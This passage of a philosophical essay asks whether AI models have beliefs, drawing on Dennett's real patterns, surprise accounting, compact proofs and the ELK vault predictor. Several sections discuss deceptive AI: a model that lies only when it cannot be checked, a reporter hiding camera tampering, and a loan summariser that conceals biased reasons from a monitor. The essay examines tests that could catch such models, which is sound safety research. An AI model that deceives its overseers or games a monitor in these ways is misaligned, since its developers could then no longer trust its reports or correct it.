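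To classify a new case, we check whether the events in the explanation happened: a glider appeared, and nothing blocked its path. If two separate gliders happened to hit the sensors 100 steps apart, the explanation doesn't apply. It may also fail to apply when a *glider gun*, a configuration that emits gliders, produced the glider. The normal explanation includes how gliders form in the initial grid, so a glider with another origin counts as an anomaly. We could try to define a glider as the most recent common cause of both sensors firing, but it isn't clear how to do this in general.

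On the explanation test, the model in this example knows about gliders even though it computes only cells. That seems useful, because people want to ask the vault's predictor about diamonds, not atoms. But the test is also very easy to pass. Nozick's Martians would know about stockbrokers simply because stockbrokers explain regularities in the Martians' calculations.

### Scoring an explanation by its surprise

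Without a limit on length, a list of everything that happened would count as an excellent explanation. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) proposes scoring explanations in bits. The score is the surprise of the explanation itself, meaning how many things in it just happen to be so, plus the surprise of the phenomenon given the explanation. This sum has the same form as a two-part code.

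The example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. One half combines them through a tree of seven gates, each AND or OR, with NOT gates on some of the connections. The other half is a tree of the same shape with the same inputs, and a final gate combines the outputs of the two halves. The circuit looks random but always outputs TRUE.

| Explanation so far | Bits to state it | Surprise left | Total |
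|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs could give TRUE or FALSE, so describing the outputs takes 256 bits. An OR gate outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs, so knowing that the final gate is OR lowers the surprise to 256 × log₂(4/3), or 106.25 bits. Stating that the gate is OR and not AND takes one bit.

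The two halves have 15 pairs of corresponding connections. In the eight pairs at the inputs, exactly one of the two connections has a NOT gate. In the other seven, either both have one or neither does. Stating this takes 15 bits. If we still treat the AND and OR gates as random, the results of the two halves have a correlation of −0.125, which raises the probability of TRUE to 0.78125. This saves 15.08 bits, for a net saving of only 0.08 bits.

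The last step takes only seven more bits and removes all the remaining surprise. The swapped ANDs and ORs and the pattern of NOT gates make one half the exact negation of the other, so one of them is always true. The designer had built the second half by copying the first and negating it. A random circuit would satisfy all 23 conditions with probability 2⁻²³, so there is no reason to expect a shorter explanation.

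"Always TRUE" would pass Dennett's test because it describes the outputs perfectly, as it would for any circuit that behaves this way. The weights determine the outputs, so someone who could run the circuit without any computation would have nothing left to explain. Surprise accounting, unlike Dennett's test, treats an output as surprising until the explanation makes it likely, and checking every input by brute force is no better than having no explanation.

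The figures depend on which alternatives we compare the circuit with. The final gate takes one bit to specify because AND and OR were the only options and were equally likely. If all 16 possible two-input gates had been equally likely, it would have taken four. A trained network has no obvious class of alternatives, so we again face the problem of choosing a reference machine.

### Compact proofs and sparse dictionaries

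A proof's length can also measure how well somebody understands a network. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to find the largest of several numbers. They then wrote several proofs that its accuracy was at least a certain level. As the Alignment Research Center describes their work, one proof checks every input, which gives the best possible bound but takes very long. Lists of four numbers between 0 and 63, for example, would require 16.8 million checks. Proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no work. Between these extremes, proofs that used more of the network's structure gave better bounds for their length.

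The Center expects this approach to fail for large networks because a proof has to allow for the worst possible interactions among all their parts. It prefers *heuristic explanations*, in which we assume that parts don't interact in unexpected ways unless somebody has found that they do. We reason like this when we estimate that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although nobody has proved it. For the same small transformer, a heuristic explanation gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' bounds were, but an estimate, unlike a proved bound, may be wrong.

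Researchers can also use description length to judge a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that represents each set of activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. If a layer has 768 activations, storing them at eight bits each takes 6,144 bits. If 32 of 16,384 features are enough to reconstruct them, naming the features takes about 330 bits and recording their strengths at eight bits each takes another 256, for a total of about 586 bits.

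But the dictionary contains 12.6 million numbers, or about 101 million bits. Using it saves bits overall only after about 18,100 sets of activations, and later still if we have to correct errors in the reconstructions. A larger dictionary may need fewer features each time but takes more bits to describe. At the extreme, it would have an entry for every input and become a lookup table. A good score shows only that the features describe the activations compactly, not that they explain why the network's predictions succeed. The score also leaves out the bits needed to say in words what each feature means.

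### The programme in 2025 and 2026

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets out a plan to estimate a network's average output from its structure at least as well as by running it on random inputs. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating its probability by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew the events were independent could estimate each event's probability separately, using about three million runs in all, and multiply the results.

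The Center conjectures that every network has an explanation that makes such estimates possible and whose length is at most proportional to the network's. The estimates must be good for randomly chosen questions, so that the explanation can't simply contain the answer. An explanation counts as "short" here if it is not much longer than the weights, so it may be as large as the network and just as hard for people to read. This is a much weaker requirement than Dennett's.

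*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method for doing this in simple layered networks with random weights. These networks are untrained, so they have no learned structure to explain. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a researcher there guesses that some form of compression will be the best way to describe learned structure. A short program containing the rules of some board games and a learning algorithm could reproduce AlphaZero, a game-playing network, after an enormous amount of computation. A series of longer but faster programs might then describe its structure. He admits that the Center doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial problem of this type, and that its work on detecting anomalies is mostly on hold.

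David Matolcsi worked at the Center until January 2025 and left because he doubted that its plans would succeed. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, he worries mainly that some things a model does have no explanation inside the model. The language model GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the words occurred together in its training data, and no account of its weights will explain why Obama became president. But if we accept such regularities as brute facts, we might also accept "the model behaves nicely when asked" as one, and we could then miss deception.

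A member of the Center conceded that any realistic use of its methods would have to deal with this problem. In 2026, another researcher, who had returned to the Center, argued in a fuller reply that brute facts belong only to the data, and that everything about the network's computation should have an explanation. On this view, if a model wins 96.2% fewer chess games after losing its queen, the explanation should let us predict that figure without playing the games.

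The reply relies on simplicity to handle facts about the data. It takes very little to state that "Obama" follows "Barack", whereas the claim that a particular model always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the model. A method that favors simple facts would therefore accept the first without explanation and require an explanation of the second. This is reasonable in principle, but the Center has not yet tested it on a network trained on real data.

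In *Returning to ARC*, also from 2026, the Center's executive director describes the programme as two bets. The first is that everything a network does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, to which he gives less than even odds. He gives the Center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals, a chance Matolcsi put near zero.

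### Whether the shortest explanation mentions what the model knows

The shortest explanation of a model's success may leave out some of what the model knows. Suppose that describing how the predictor handles camera tampering takes 200 bits, and that each tampered scene takes 20 more bits to encode without this description. Including the description then shortens the total length of explanation and data only if the data contain more than ten tampered scenes. If we explain only the predictor's success on scenes without tampering, the shortest explanation won't mention tampering, even if the predictor could already predict what a tampered camera would show.

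A short explanation can also succeed without giving the relevant detail. Matolcsi points out that we explain the food on a shop's shelves by saying that the staff are competent and that stacking the shelves is their job. We could likewise explain why the vault's cameras keep showing a diamond by saying that a very competent AI wants them to. This is the intentional stance in its shortest form, and it applies equally well whether the AI protects the diamond or tampers with the cameras.

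The test also depends on what counts as mentioning a fact. The 23-bit explanation of the circuit lists matching gates but never states that one half is the negation of the other, though anyone who knows a little logic can work this out. If we count everything that follows from an explanation, then the network's weights alone would mention everything about its behaviour, but if we count only explicit statements, the result depends on how we phrase the explanation.

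The test can also make the opposite error and attribute to a model a theory that it doesn't have. Matolcsi imagines a model that knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth but has no theory connecting the two. If stating the facts separately takes 40 bits each, and deriving both from gravity takes 60 bits in total, the shortest explanation of the model's success includes gravity.

While Matolcsi was at the Center, it held that an explanation should contain only as much about the world as the model knows. This can't be part of a definition of knowledge, because it assumes that we can already tell what the model knows, though it might work for building an anomaly detector. The 2026 reply suggests including whatever facts about the environment are needed to predict the model's training loss. Those facts should cover at least everything the model could have learned, but they might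 also include things it doesn't know, such as gravity.

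## Interpretations that predict equally well but attribute different beliefs

Two different descriptions of behaviour may be equally short and accurate. Near the end of *Real Patterns*, Dennett imagines that Brown and Jones each have a compact interpretation of a woman called Ella that predicts her behaviour reliably in the long run. The interpretations broadly agree about her beliefs and desires but differ on some points, so Brown and Jones sometimes make different predictions. In the most dramatic case, Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't.

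Brown and Jones each have a record of hits and misses in predicting what Ella will do. When they agree and are wrong, both attribute the error to noise. When they disagree, each is sometimes right, and Dennett supposes that these successes follow no pattern that either man could use to improve his interpretation. If Ella kills herself, Jones can call his error noise, as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster.

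Description length gives some support to calling the miss noise, although doing so sounds like an excuse. If Jones allows for errors in 10% of his predictions, each miss adds 3.3 bits to the description. Dennett says that an interpreter goes wrong when he defends his view with ever stranger stories, for instance that Ella mistook the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil. Such a story takes far more than 3.3 bits to state, so calling the miss noise is the better defence. The same calculation also adds 3.3 bits whether Jones fails to predict a suicide or a dinner order.

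### Why Dennett says no deeper fact decides

Dennett concludes that the two patterns are equally real and that observers choose between them on practical grounds, though he grants that the evidence would swing towards Brown in the last seconds before Ella's death. He also grants that an observer with enough detail about Ella might have predicted the outcome earlier, but looking for that detail would have meant leaving the intentional stance for the design or physical stance. Jones and Brown had agreed to treat such details as noise for the sake of practical prediction, and on other occasions the details would have favoured Jones.

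Davidson's comparison with temperature scales doesn't cover this case, because no formula turns Brown's prediction about Ella into Jones's. People who use different temperature scales always expect the same weather, since a formula turns any Fahrenheit reading into a Celsius one.

Dennett also mentions, in a footnote, two people who agree exactly on what a machine will do but disagree about which of its outputs are errors. Suppose a machine rounds 2.5 to 2 and 3.5 to 4. One observer says it rounds halves up and made a mistake with 2.5, and the other says it rounds halves down and made a mistake with 3.5. Dennett thinks the question of which machine it really is has no answer. In this example, though, a third observer might notice that the machine always rounds halves to the nearest even number and count neither output as an error, so a tie between two interpretations may only mean that nobody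 has found the best one.

Something similar can happen with Ella. Suppose Brown and Jones have each made 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and got 900 right. Correcting either man's errors takes about 469 bits. If they disagreed 100 times and each was right in 50 of those cases, they were both right in 850 of the 900 cases in which they agreed. Someone who uses both interpretations can be 94% confident when they agree and assign even odds when they disagree, which reduces the total to about 379 bits. Stating the second interpretation also takes bits, which offset the 90 saved, but the saving grows with the number of predictions, so eventually the combination gives a shorter description than either interpretation alone. It gives even odds on Ella's suicide. Dennett could answer that the combination is a betting system and not an interpretation, because it doesn't describe one agent with one set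 of beliefs.

His view descends from the philosopher W. V. Quine's thesis about translation. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and the speaker's assent and dissent fit both. Noam Chomsky objected that evidence leaves every scientific theory open in this way. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Quine replied that translation has a further problem. A theory of the physical world, once we adopt it, settles the physical facts, but even all those facts leave the translation open. Quine called this further problem *indeterminacy*, meaning that there is no fact about which translation is right, whereas in ordinary *underdetermination* there may be a fact that the evidence doesn't reveal.

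### The reply from cryptography

The computer scientist John McCarthy (1986) told Dennett in a letter that examples of double interpretation were misleading because they were so rare. He called this "the argument from cryptography". A fairly long coded message almost never has two solutions that differ much, and he expected the same of interpretations of reasonably elaborate robots.

The mathematician Claude Shannon had worked out how long a message must be. In a simple substitution cipher, each letter of the alphabet stands for another. There are 26! possible keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶, so naming one takes 88.4 bits. Each letter could carry up to 4.7 bits, but a letter of ordinary English carries only about 1.5 because so much of it is predictable. The difference of 3.2 bits is the redundancy. If a wrong key turns the message into random letters, the chance that N of them make sensible English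 is about 2^(−3.2N). The expected number of wrong keys that still give a sensible message is therefore about

2^(88.4 − 3.2N),

which falls to one when N is 88.4/3.2, or about 28 letters. This length, the entropy of the key divided by the redundancy per letter, is the *unicity distance*. At 40 letters, the expected number of wrong solutions is about one in 800 billion.

McCarthy (1988) wrote Shannon's formula on a line by itself in *Review of The Intentional Stance and Elbow Room for AI*, but did not use it in any argument there or in a later draft, *Review of three books by Daniel Dennett* (1989), where it also appears. He made the argument in words in *Small Intentional Systems* (1979), where he asked whether *Uncle Tom's Cabin* could really be a chemistry book in another language, and answered that experience with ciphers shows it could not.

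McCarthy gave the fullest version in a reply to Searle, who had imagined a man answering Chinese messages by following rules, without understanding a word. Searle held that the man could just as well interpret the symbols as chess moves, and an onlooker could interpret them as stock-market predictions. McCarthy (1989) answered in *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article* that if the character for "dog" means IBM in one sentence, it has to mean IBM in the next, where the other characters already have meanings too, so the new interpretation soon breaks down. Somebody could invent a language in which the whole conversation was about stocks, but its rules would be about as long as the conversation, like the labels that made a stone follow the ball.

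McCarthy then extends the argument to minds. Suppose a scientist can observe a robot's internal states, matches some of them to beliefs and goals, and explains most of its behaviour by assuming that it does what it believes will achieve its goals. If the behaviour is varied enough, McCarthy thinks that finding a substantially different matching that works as well is about as likely as all the air in a room collecting at one end. In his view, we can choose whether to say that the robot "really has" those beliefs, but we have no better basis for attributing beliefs to one another.

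Dennett came to accept much of this. He agreed that two good solutions are very improbable when the constraints are strong, but he thought they were still possible. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he still held in 2018 that there can always be "a tie for first" between two interpretations.

### When the analogy holds for minds

Shannon's estimate assumes that a wrong key produces random text, which is false when the wrong key differs from the right one only in a letter the message hardly uses. McCarthy gives the example of a French cryptogram with two solutions. In both, the prisoner has said nothing, but in one he is dead ("mort") and in the other he is strong ("fort"). The letters m and f appear nowhere else in the message, so the other 29 letters fit both solutions equally well. McCarthy says this is about as much ambiguity as we can expect, but the one-letter difference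 leaves open whether the prisoner is alive.

The same is true of interpretations. Suppose that stating an interpretation of Ella takes 10,000 bits. A wrong interpretation chosen at random gets half of all yes-or-no predictions right by chance, so about 10,000 observations would eliminate nearly all of the 2^10,000 candidates. But eliminating a rival that differs from the right one in only one prediction in a thousand takes about a thousand observations on average, and more if Ella's behaviour is noisy. No observation will eliminate a rival that differs only in situations that never arise. The cryptographic argument therefore rules out an interpretation on which Ella is secretly discussing chemistry, but does little to rule out Jones's.

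The argument also depends on redundancy. If every string of letters were a sensible message, every key would give a solution, and a longer cryptogram would not help. For minds, the redundancy has to come from assumptions about what a rational agent would believe, want and do. If we allow any desires and any kind of reasoning, any behaviour makes sense under any assignment of beliefs. McCarthy also conceded that double interpretations arise when a problem has some symmetry, and beliefs, desires and reasoning have several symmetries.

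### A planner and a reward for every policy

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studies an observer who tries to infer a person's values from their behavior. It models the person with a *reward function* R, which scores each action in each state, and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a *policy*, a rule that specifies what the person does in every state. The planner contains all of the person's reasoning, including biases. The observer knows the whole policy π and how the world works, and looks for a pair (p, R) such that p(R) = π.

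Any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the person's policy π, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces π. More observation can't narrow down the reward function, since the observer is already assumed to know everything the person would do. An AI can't avoid the risk by acting cautiously either, because whatever it does on the person's behalf, some reward function makes the result at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

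When scientists have too many hypotheses, they usually prefer the simple ones, so Armstrong and Mindermann measure each pair by its Kolmogorov complexity. They describe three *degenerate* pairs with low complexity, and also show that we can negate both halves of the sensible pair. For a chess player who usually plays well but sometimes blunders, the pairs are as follows.

| Pair | What the player wants | How the player chooses | Which moves are mistakes |
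|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | To win | Plans ahead, imperfectly | The blunders |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Makes these moves whatever the reward | None |
| Greedy | To make exactly these moves | Takes the most rewarding move | None |
| Anti-greedy | To avoid exactly these moves | Takes the least rewarding move | All of them |
| Sensible, negated | To lose | Plans as if trying to win | The good moves |

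Suppose the shortest program for the player's policy takes 10,000 bits. Running any pair's planner on its reward function produces the policy, so if the instruction to do this takes 20 bits, no pair can be shorter than 9,980 bits. Each degenerate pair needs only the policy and a short wrapper, such as "reward whatever the policy does". If the wrapper takes 50 bits, the pair takes at most 10,050, so the sensible pair can be at most 70 bits shorter. Negating a pair also takes only a few bits, so simplicity can hardly distinguish a wish to win from a wish to lose.

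The proof requires a programming language in which these wrappers and negations are short. In a language built for the purpose, the sensible pair could be written as the single symbol "0", which would easily make it the simplest. The result therefore depends on the choice of language, which is the reference machine problem again. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if it can express the basic operations briefly, but how brief is brief enough is a matter of judgement.

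They also conjecture that the sensible pair is considerably longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes, and by how much. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods. A full account of their values would have to include how large this bias is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about what is rational, so the policy alone doesn't seem to determine it. These arguments are plausible but don't prove the conjecture. The shortest program for the policy might work by computing what the player wants and how the player plans, in which case the sensible pair would be about as short as any other.

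An interpretationist could use this possibility to respond to the result. If the shortest program for the "greedy" pair contains a wish to win and an imperfect planner, and then adds a reward for whatever moves the planner produces, the wish and the planner account for all the compression, so we have no reason to count the added reward as a real pattern. But this reply depends on the program's internal structure, while Dennett's test measures only how well and how briefly an interpretation predicts.

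Dennett's more direct answer is to assume from the start that the player is rational and has ordinary desires. Assuming rationality excludes the indifferent and anti-greedy planners, as well as the one that plays to win because it wants to lose. Assuming ordinary desires excludes the wish to make exactly these moves. Armstrong and Mindermann recommend assumptions of this sort, which they call *normative* because they express a view about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They argue that observation alone can't supply these assumptions. People agree fairly well about one another's wishes and mistakes, so they must already share some of them. The intentional stance thus survives the result, but much of what we attribute to a person by using it comes from these assumptions, which predictive success can't test.

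### Beliefs depend on desires

Armstrong and Mindermann want to know what a person values, and their planner does not separate false beliefs from other causes of bad decisions. The SmartVault's developers instead want to know what a system believes, which they can infer from its actions only if they know what it wants.

Two guards must each decide whether to sound an alarm. The first thinks there is a 10% chance of a theft and cares 20 times as much about stopping a thief as about avoiding a false alarm. The second thinks the chance is 69% and cares about both equally. A guard should sound the alarm if the odds of a theft, multiplied by how many times as much he cares about stopping a thief, are greater than 1. The result is about 2.2 for both guards (1/9 × 20 for the first and 69/31 × 1 for the second). By Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies both guards' odds by the same factor, so they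 will keep making the same decision however much evidence arrives.

We could offer each guard a bet that there has been a theft. The second guard will accept much worse odds than the first, provided that a dollar is worth as much to each of them after a theft as before it. If the first guard has to pay for whatever goes missing, a dollar may be worth 20 times as much to him after a theft, and he will then bet exactly as the second does. In general, we can multiply the probability of any state by some factor and divide the value the agent places on each outcome in that state by the same factor without changing the agent's choices.

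With people, we usually know enough about their desires that this doesn't matter. The philosopher David Lewis listed six constraints that an interpretation of a speaker should meet. One of them, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a principle of truthfulness, by which we take the speaker to assert only what he considers very probable. If two interpretations met all six constraints perfectly and still attributed radically different beliefs, Lewis would have concluded that we had missed a constraint.

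We can't assume that a language model is truthful. If a model says that the diamond is safe, it may believe this and want to inform us, or it may believe the opposite and want to mislead us. Both interpretations predict the same answer. Collecting many answers may help if we can check some of them, but a model that misleads us only when we can't check will look honest in every answer we can check.

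Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that claims about a language model's beliefs and goals are at best difficult to establish and may be underdetermined. In one of their examples, a model is trained to summarise loan applications for another copy of itself, which decides whether to grant the loan. Training rewards decisions that favour certain nationalities, while a monitor penalises any mention of nationality. The model learns to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It may be concealing its reasons from the monitor, or it may have acquired a habit of describing some people harshly, without any belief about the monitor.

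Smith and colleagues recommend changing what the model has reason to believe and watching how its behaviour changes. Their analogy is a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door. Developers could tell the loan model that the monitor is switched off. A model that was hiding its reasons might then start to mention nationality, while one that left it out from habit should not. But the test assumes that the model believes what developers tell it. A prompt can also alter the beliefs it was meant to test, and a model may only be playing a role.

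### The two reporters as rival interpretations

The direct translator and the human simulator each amount to an interpretation of the predictor. They agree on every labelled scene, but after a theft with doctored footage they attribute opposite beliefs about the diamond to the predictor. More labelled scenes of the same kind would not favour either interpretation, just as a longer message would not help a reader decide between "mort" and "fort" if it never used m or f again.

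So far, the labelled scenes only underdetermine what the predictor believes, and they cover a small part of what it can do. Suppose someone adds a step to the action sequence that disconnects whatever is feeding the false picture to the camera. A predictor that has kept track of the theft will now predict footage of an empty pedestal, which nobody would expect from a system that believes the diamond is safe. The developers may not know which step to add, because they can't follow the tampering. But on Dennett's view a pattern can be real even if nobody finds it, so his test often implies that the predictor believes the diamond is gone. When it does, there is a fact about what the predictor believes, even though the labelled scenes don't settle it.

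If the two interpretations tied on everything the predictor could ever output, the developers could still examine its internals. Brown and Jones ignored such details because they wanted quick predictions about Ella. The developers already have exact predictions of the footage and want to know what lies behind them, so they don't have that reason to stop at the intentional stance. If a feature responds to the tampering and causes the predictor to get the footage right, that would be a reason to prefer the direct translator. Lewis could treat this as the missing constraint. But belief would then depend on internal causes as well as predictive success, which concedes something to the representationalist.

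Even if two interpretations of the predictor's belief are truly tied, the diamond is either in the vault or not. Dennett lets observers choose between tied interpretations on practical grounds, and here one mistake is much worse than the other. If losing the diamond is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary inspection, the developers should inspect the vault whenever the chance of a theft exceeds 1%, so a tie between "safe" and "gone" is more than enough reason to inspect. A reporter that gave only one of the two interpretations would leave out what the developers most need to know, which is that the other fits equally well.

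"No fact of the matter" is a better answer when the predictor has no use for the information. Suppose the tampering is permanent, so that no later action could make any sensor depend on the room again. The predictor has to keep track of the false picture, but where the diamond went makes no difference to any footage it will predict. Its behaviour and internals might not settle whether it believes the thief still has the diamond or dropped it on the way out. A reporter could give this answer without misleading anyone, provided it also reported the tampering.

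## Whether compressing a model's behaviour is enough to say it knows

Suppose one interpretation of a language model predicts its behaviour well and has no serious rival. An interpretationist will say that the model has the beliefs it is given in that interpretation. A representationalist will answer that we have found a good way to predict the model but still have to find out whether anything inside it is a belief.

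### Names that nobody has used before

Some people who deny that language models have beliefs compare them to libraries or printing presses, which pass on what people have written. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call this view *bibliotechnism* and begin by defending it. A photocopy of a biography refers to Shakespeare because the biographer did, even if the page fell into the copier by accident. They call this kind of meaning *derivative*. New sentences can have it too. If a program takes "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and swaps in another name from its data, it may produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This sentence is false, but it has meaning because the name comes from people who used it to refer to Obama and the structure comes from a sentence that somebody meant.

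Names that a model invents are harder to explain this way. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT to pick a historical figure, make up a new name for that person and state facts using it. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had used it for him before, so the model can't have copied the reference.

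A bibliotechnist could look elsewhere for a human intention. It might come from the people who rated the model's answers during training, but Lederman and Mahowald expect that models without such training could do the task too. It might come from the model's creators or whoever wrote the prompt. But the name would seem to refer to Robespierre even if the creators had built the model only to measure the probabilities of sentences, or if a random process had produced the prompt. Lederman and Mahowald find the reader's intentions the most promising source, but they worry that a reader would understand the same words equally well if the wind had blown them into the sand, even though the words would then mean nothing.

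Saying that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre is simpler, and it also predicts how the model will answer further questions. Suppose we ask yes-or-no questions about Marion Starlight, and 90% of the answers are right for Robespierre. Each answer then takes 0.47 bits to encode instead of one. Picking Robespierre out of 10,000 historical figures takes 13.3 bits, so the hypothesis saves bits overall from the 26th question. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anybody who gives interpretationism some credence should become more confident that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

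The calculation shows that a short description of the answers has to mention Robespierre, but not that it has to mention an intention. "The model continues the text as if the name were Robespierre's" predicts the same answers without mentioning one. An interpretationist can reply that the two hypotheses are the same, because intending a name to refer to somebody is just using it in this way, but someone who doesn't already accept interpretationism has little reason to agree.

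### What interpretationists attribute beliefs to

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman applied interpretationism to language models more fully in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). Goldstein compares beliefs to tectonic plates, which exist if the best theory of the geological data includes them. He thinks beliefs likewise exist if the best theory of behaviour includes them, and that they don't require structured representations inside the system. A representationalist might object that geologists take plates to be physical things that cause earthquakes, and would be dissatisfied with a theory that gave the plates no particular location.

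An interpretationist also has to decide what the believer is, because a language model holds many conversations at once and may behave quite differently in each. According to Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, Goldstein and Lederman think no set of beliefs predicts the whole model's behaviour well enough. They look instead for something whose behaviour a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs does predict, without dividing the system too finely, and they settle on roughly the single conversation. Beckmann and Butlin think a stable character, such as the helpful assistant that developers train a model to be, may also help to identify the believer.

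Smolin and Wilder have evidence that a model's answers depend on both the model and the conversation. They had two models reason about a case five separate times, then repeatedly asked for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers to a single case came from differences between its pieces of reasoning. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning still helped to predict decisions that followed another, though usually less well. It may therefore be true to say that a model knows some facts in every conversation but others only in some.

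Smith and colleagues define belief more pragmatically, saying that a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as an agent with that belief predicts its behaviour. For example, a programmer may decide that Google's Gemini is confused because it thinks he is using one packaging tool when he is using another, so he names the right tool in the prompt and tries again. On this definition, an explicit internal representation of a fact may be enough for belief but isn't necessary. Belief also becomes a matter of degree, so the question of whether a model knows something may not have a yes-or-no answer.

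The philosopher David Chalmers avoids part of the dispute by using the term *quasi-beliefs*. He defines these the way interpretationists define beliefs, but leaves open whether they are real beliefs. People who build a reporter could adopt this term without losing anything they need to predict the model. But they would still have to decide what the reporter should output when the best interpretation of the model's behaviour conflicts with what they find inside the model.

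None of these views implies that language models are conscious. For instance, *Deflating Deflationism*, a 2025 defence of attributing beliefs to these models, recommends more caution about attributing consciousness.

### Loose talk and an enormous table

In *Talking about Large Language Models* (2024), Murray Shanahan warns against taking it literally when we say that a model knows something. If we ask a model who first walked on the Moon and it answers "Neil Armstrong", we naturally say that it knows. Shanahan thinks we have really asked which words are likely to follow ours, given the statistics of a vast body of human text, and that knowing which words are likely is different from knowing about the Moon. He accepts the intentional stance as a convenient shorthand, but he worries that people will forget it is shorthand when the system talks so well, and will expect other abilities that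 go with belief in humans, such as correcting a claim by checking it against the world.

The warning applies best to a bare model that only continues text. Many models now search the web, run programs and adjust their approach when the results are unexpected. Shanahan's description is also hard to use for prediction. Nobody can work out the statistics of all human text in their head, so a person who predicts the answer "Neil Armstrong" remembers who walked on the Moon and assumes that the model has this information too. This doesn't refute Shanahan, whose point is about what knowledge is, not how best to predict a model.

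Smolin and Wilder also found that capable models' actions fit what they say. For the best models, a single stated probability predicted the other answers over 90% as well as all the remaining evidence together. Describing each case with two numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. They also fitted rules for getting from belief to decision in two of their three areas, such as kidney disease and Werewolf, and these rules worked well in the third. They acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that the models believe anything.

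Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) gives sceptics an argument against inferring knowledge from behaviour alone. In his thought experiment, programmers write down every sensible conversation up to a certain length. After each remark, a machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and types the next line. The machine would converse like a person, and the intentional stance would predict its behaviour as well as it predicts a person's. But Block thought the machine had no intelligence of its own and that all the intelligence it displayed belonged to the programmers.

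The lookup-table machine easily passes Dennett's test. Its table is in effect a bit map of everything it could say, and a description that credits it with ordinary beliefs would be vastly shorter. The table therefore contains a real pattern, but that pattern may only record what the programmers believed.

Dennett replied that nobody could build such a table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 4 × 10⁸⁴ possible inputs of just 18 pieces, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. So anything we meet that answers a wide range of questions well must have a more compact way of finding its answers. Block's defenders answer that his argument only requires that the table be possible in principle. If having a belief is just being predictable in the right way, then anything predictable in that way would have beliefs, even a table too big to build.

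This counter-reply seems right about the definition. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes William Child's distinction between *pure* interpretationism, on which being interpretable is enough for belief, and *supplemented* interpretationism, on which certain background conditions must also hold. Pure interpretationists may also have to say that thermometers have beliefs. An interpretationist who wants to exclude Block's machine can add a condition that rules out lookup tables, but that condition is about the machine's insides.

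Dennett's reply still helps us judge what our evidence supports. If a model does well in situations that nobody could have listed in advance, we can be confident that it isn't a lookup table. A fixed set of tests can't rule one out. Smolin and Wilder collected about 8,000 answers from each model in each area, and a table with that many entries would reproduce them perfectly. Only new questions would expose it. Smith and colleagues point out that a system could also be partly like Block's machine. People suspect this when they think a model has memorised the answers to a benchmark.

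### Four standards for a belief inside the model

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether an internal state of a language model represents a belief. These standards give representationalists something more definite to look for.

*Accuracy* requires the state to mark mostly true statements as true on subjects where the model should be well informed. *Coherence* requires these marks to be logically consistent, so that a statement and its negation aren't both marked true. *Uniformity* requires the same way of reading the state to work across subjects, so that a probe trained on statements about cities also works on statements about chemistry. *Use* requires the model's outputs to depend on the state.

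Dennett also asks for something like accuracy and coherence, because he assumes that an agent is rational and that most of its beliefs are true. Requiring uniformity partly replaces counting the length of a mapping, because one rule for every subject is shorter than a separate rule for each. The nonlinear maps that Sutter and colleagues trained on some names and tested on others would do badly on uniformity. Dennett's test leaves out the standard of use altogether. The maze maps that Arghal and colleagues decoded from a model may not meet that standard, because altering the activations where the probe had read the map did not change the model's moves. Block's machine would fail it too, because its entries contain no common state that stands for a belief.

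Accuracy alone doesn't show that a probe detects what a model knows, because a probe that detects what most people would say is also accurate wherever most people are right. The human simulator does well in training for the same reason. To tell the two kinds of probe apart, we need statements on which the model should know better than people do, but people have trouble labelling those statements.

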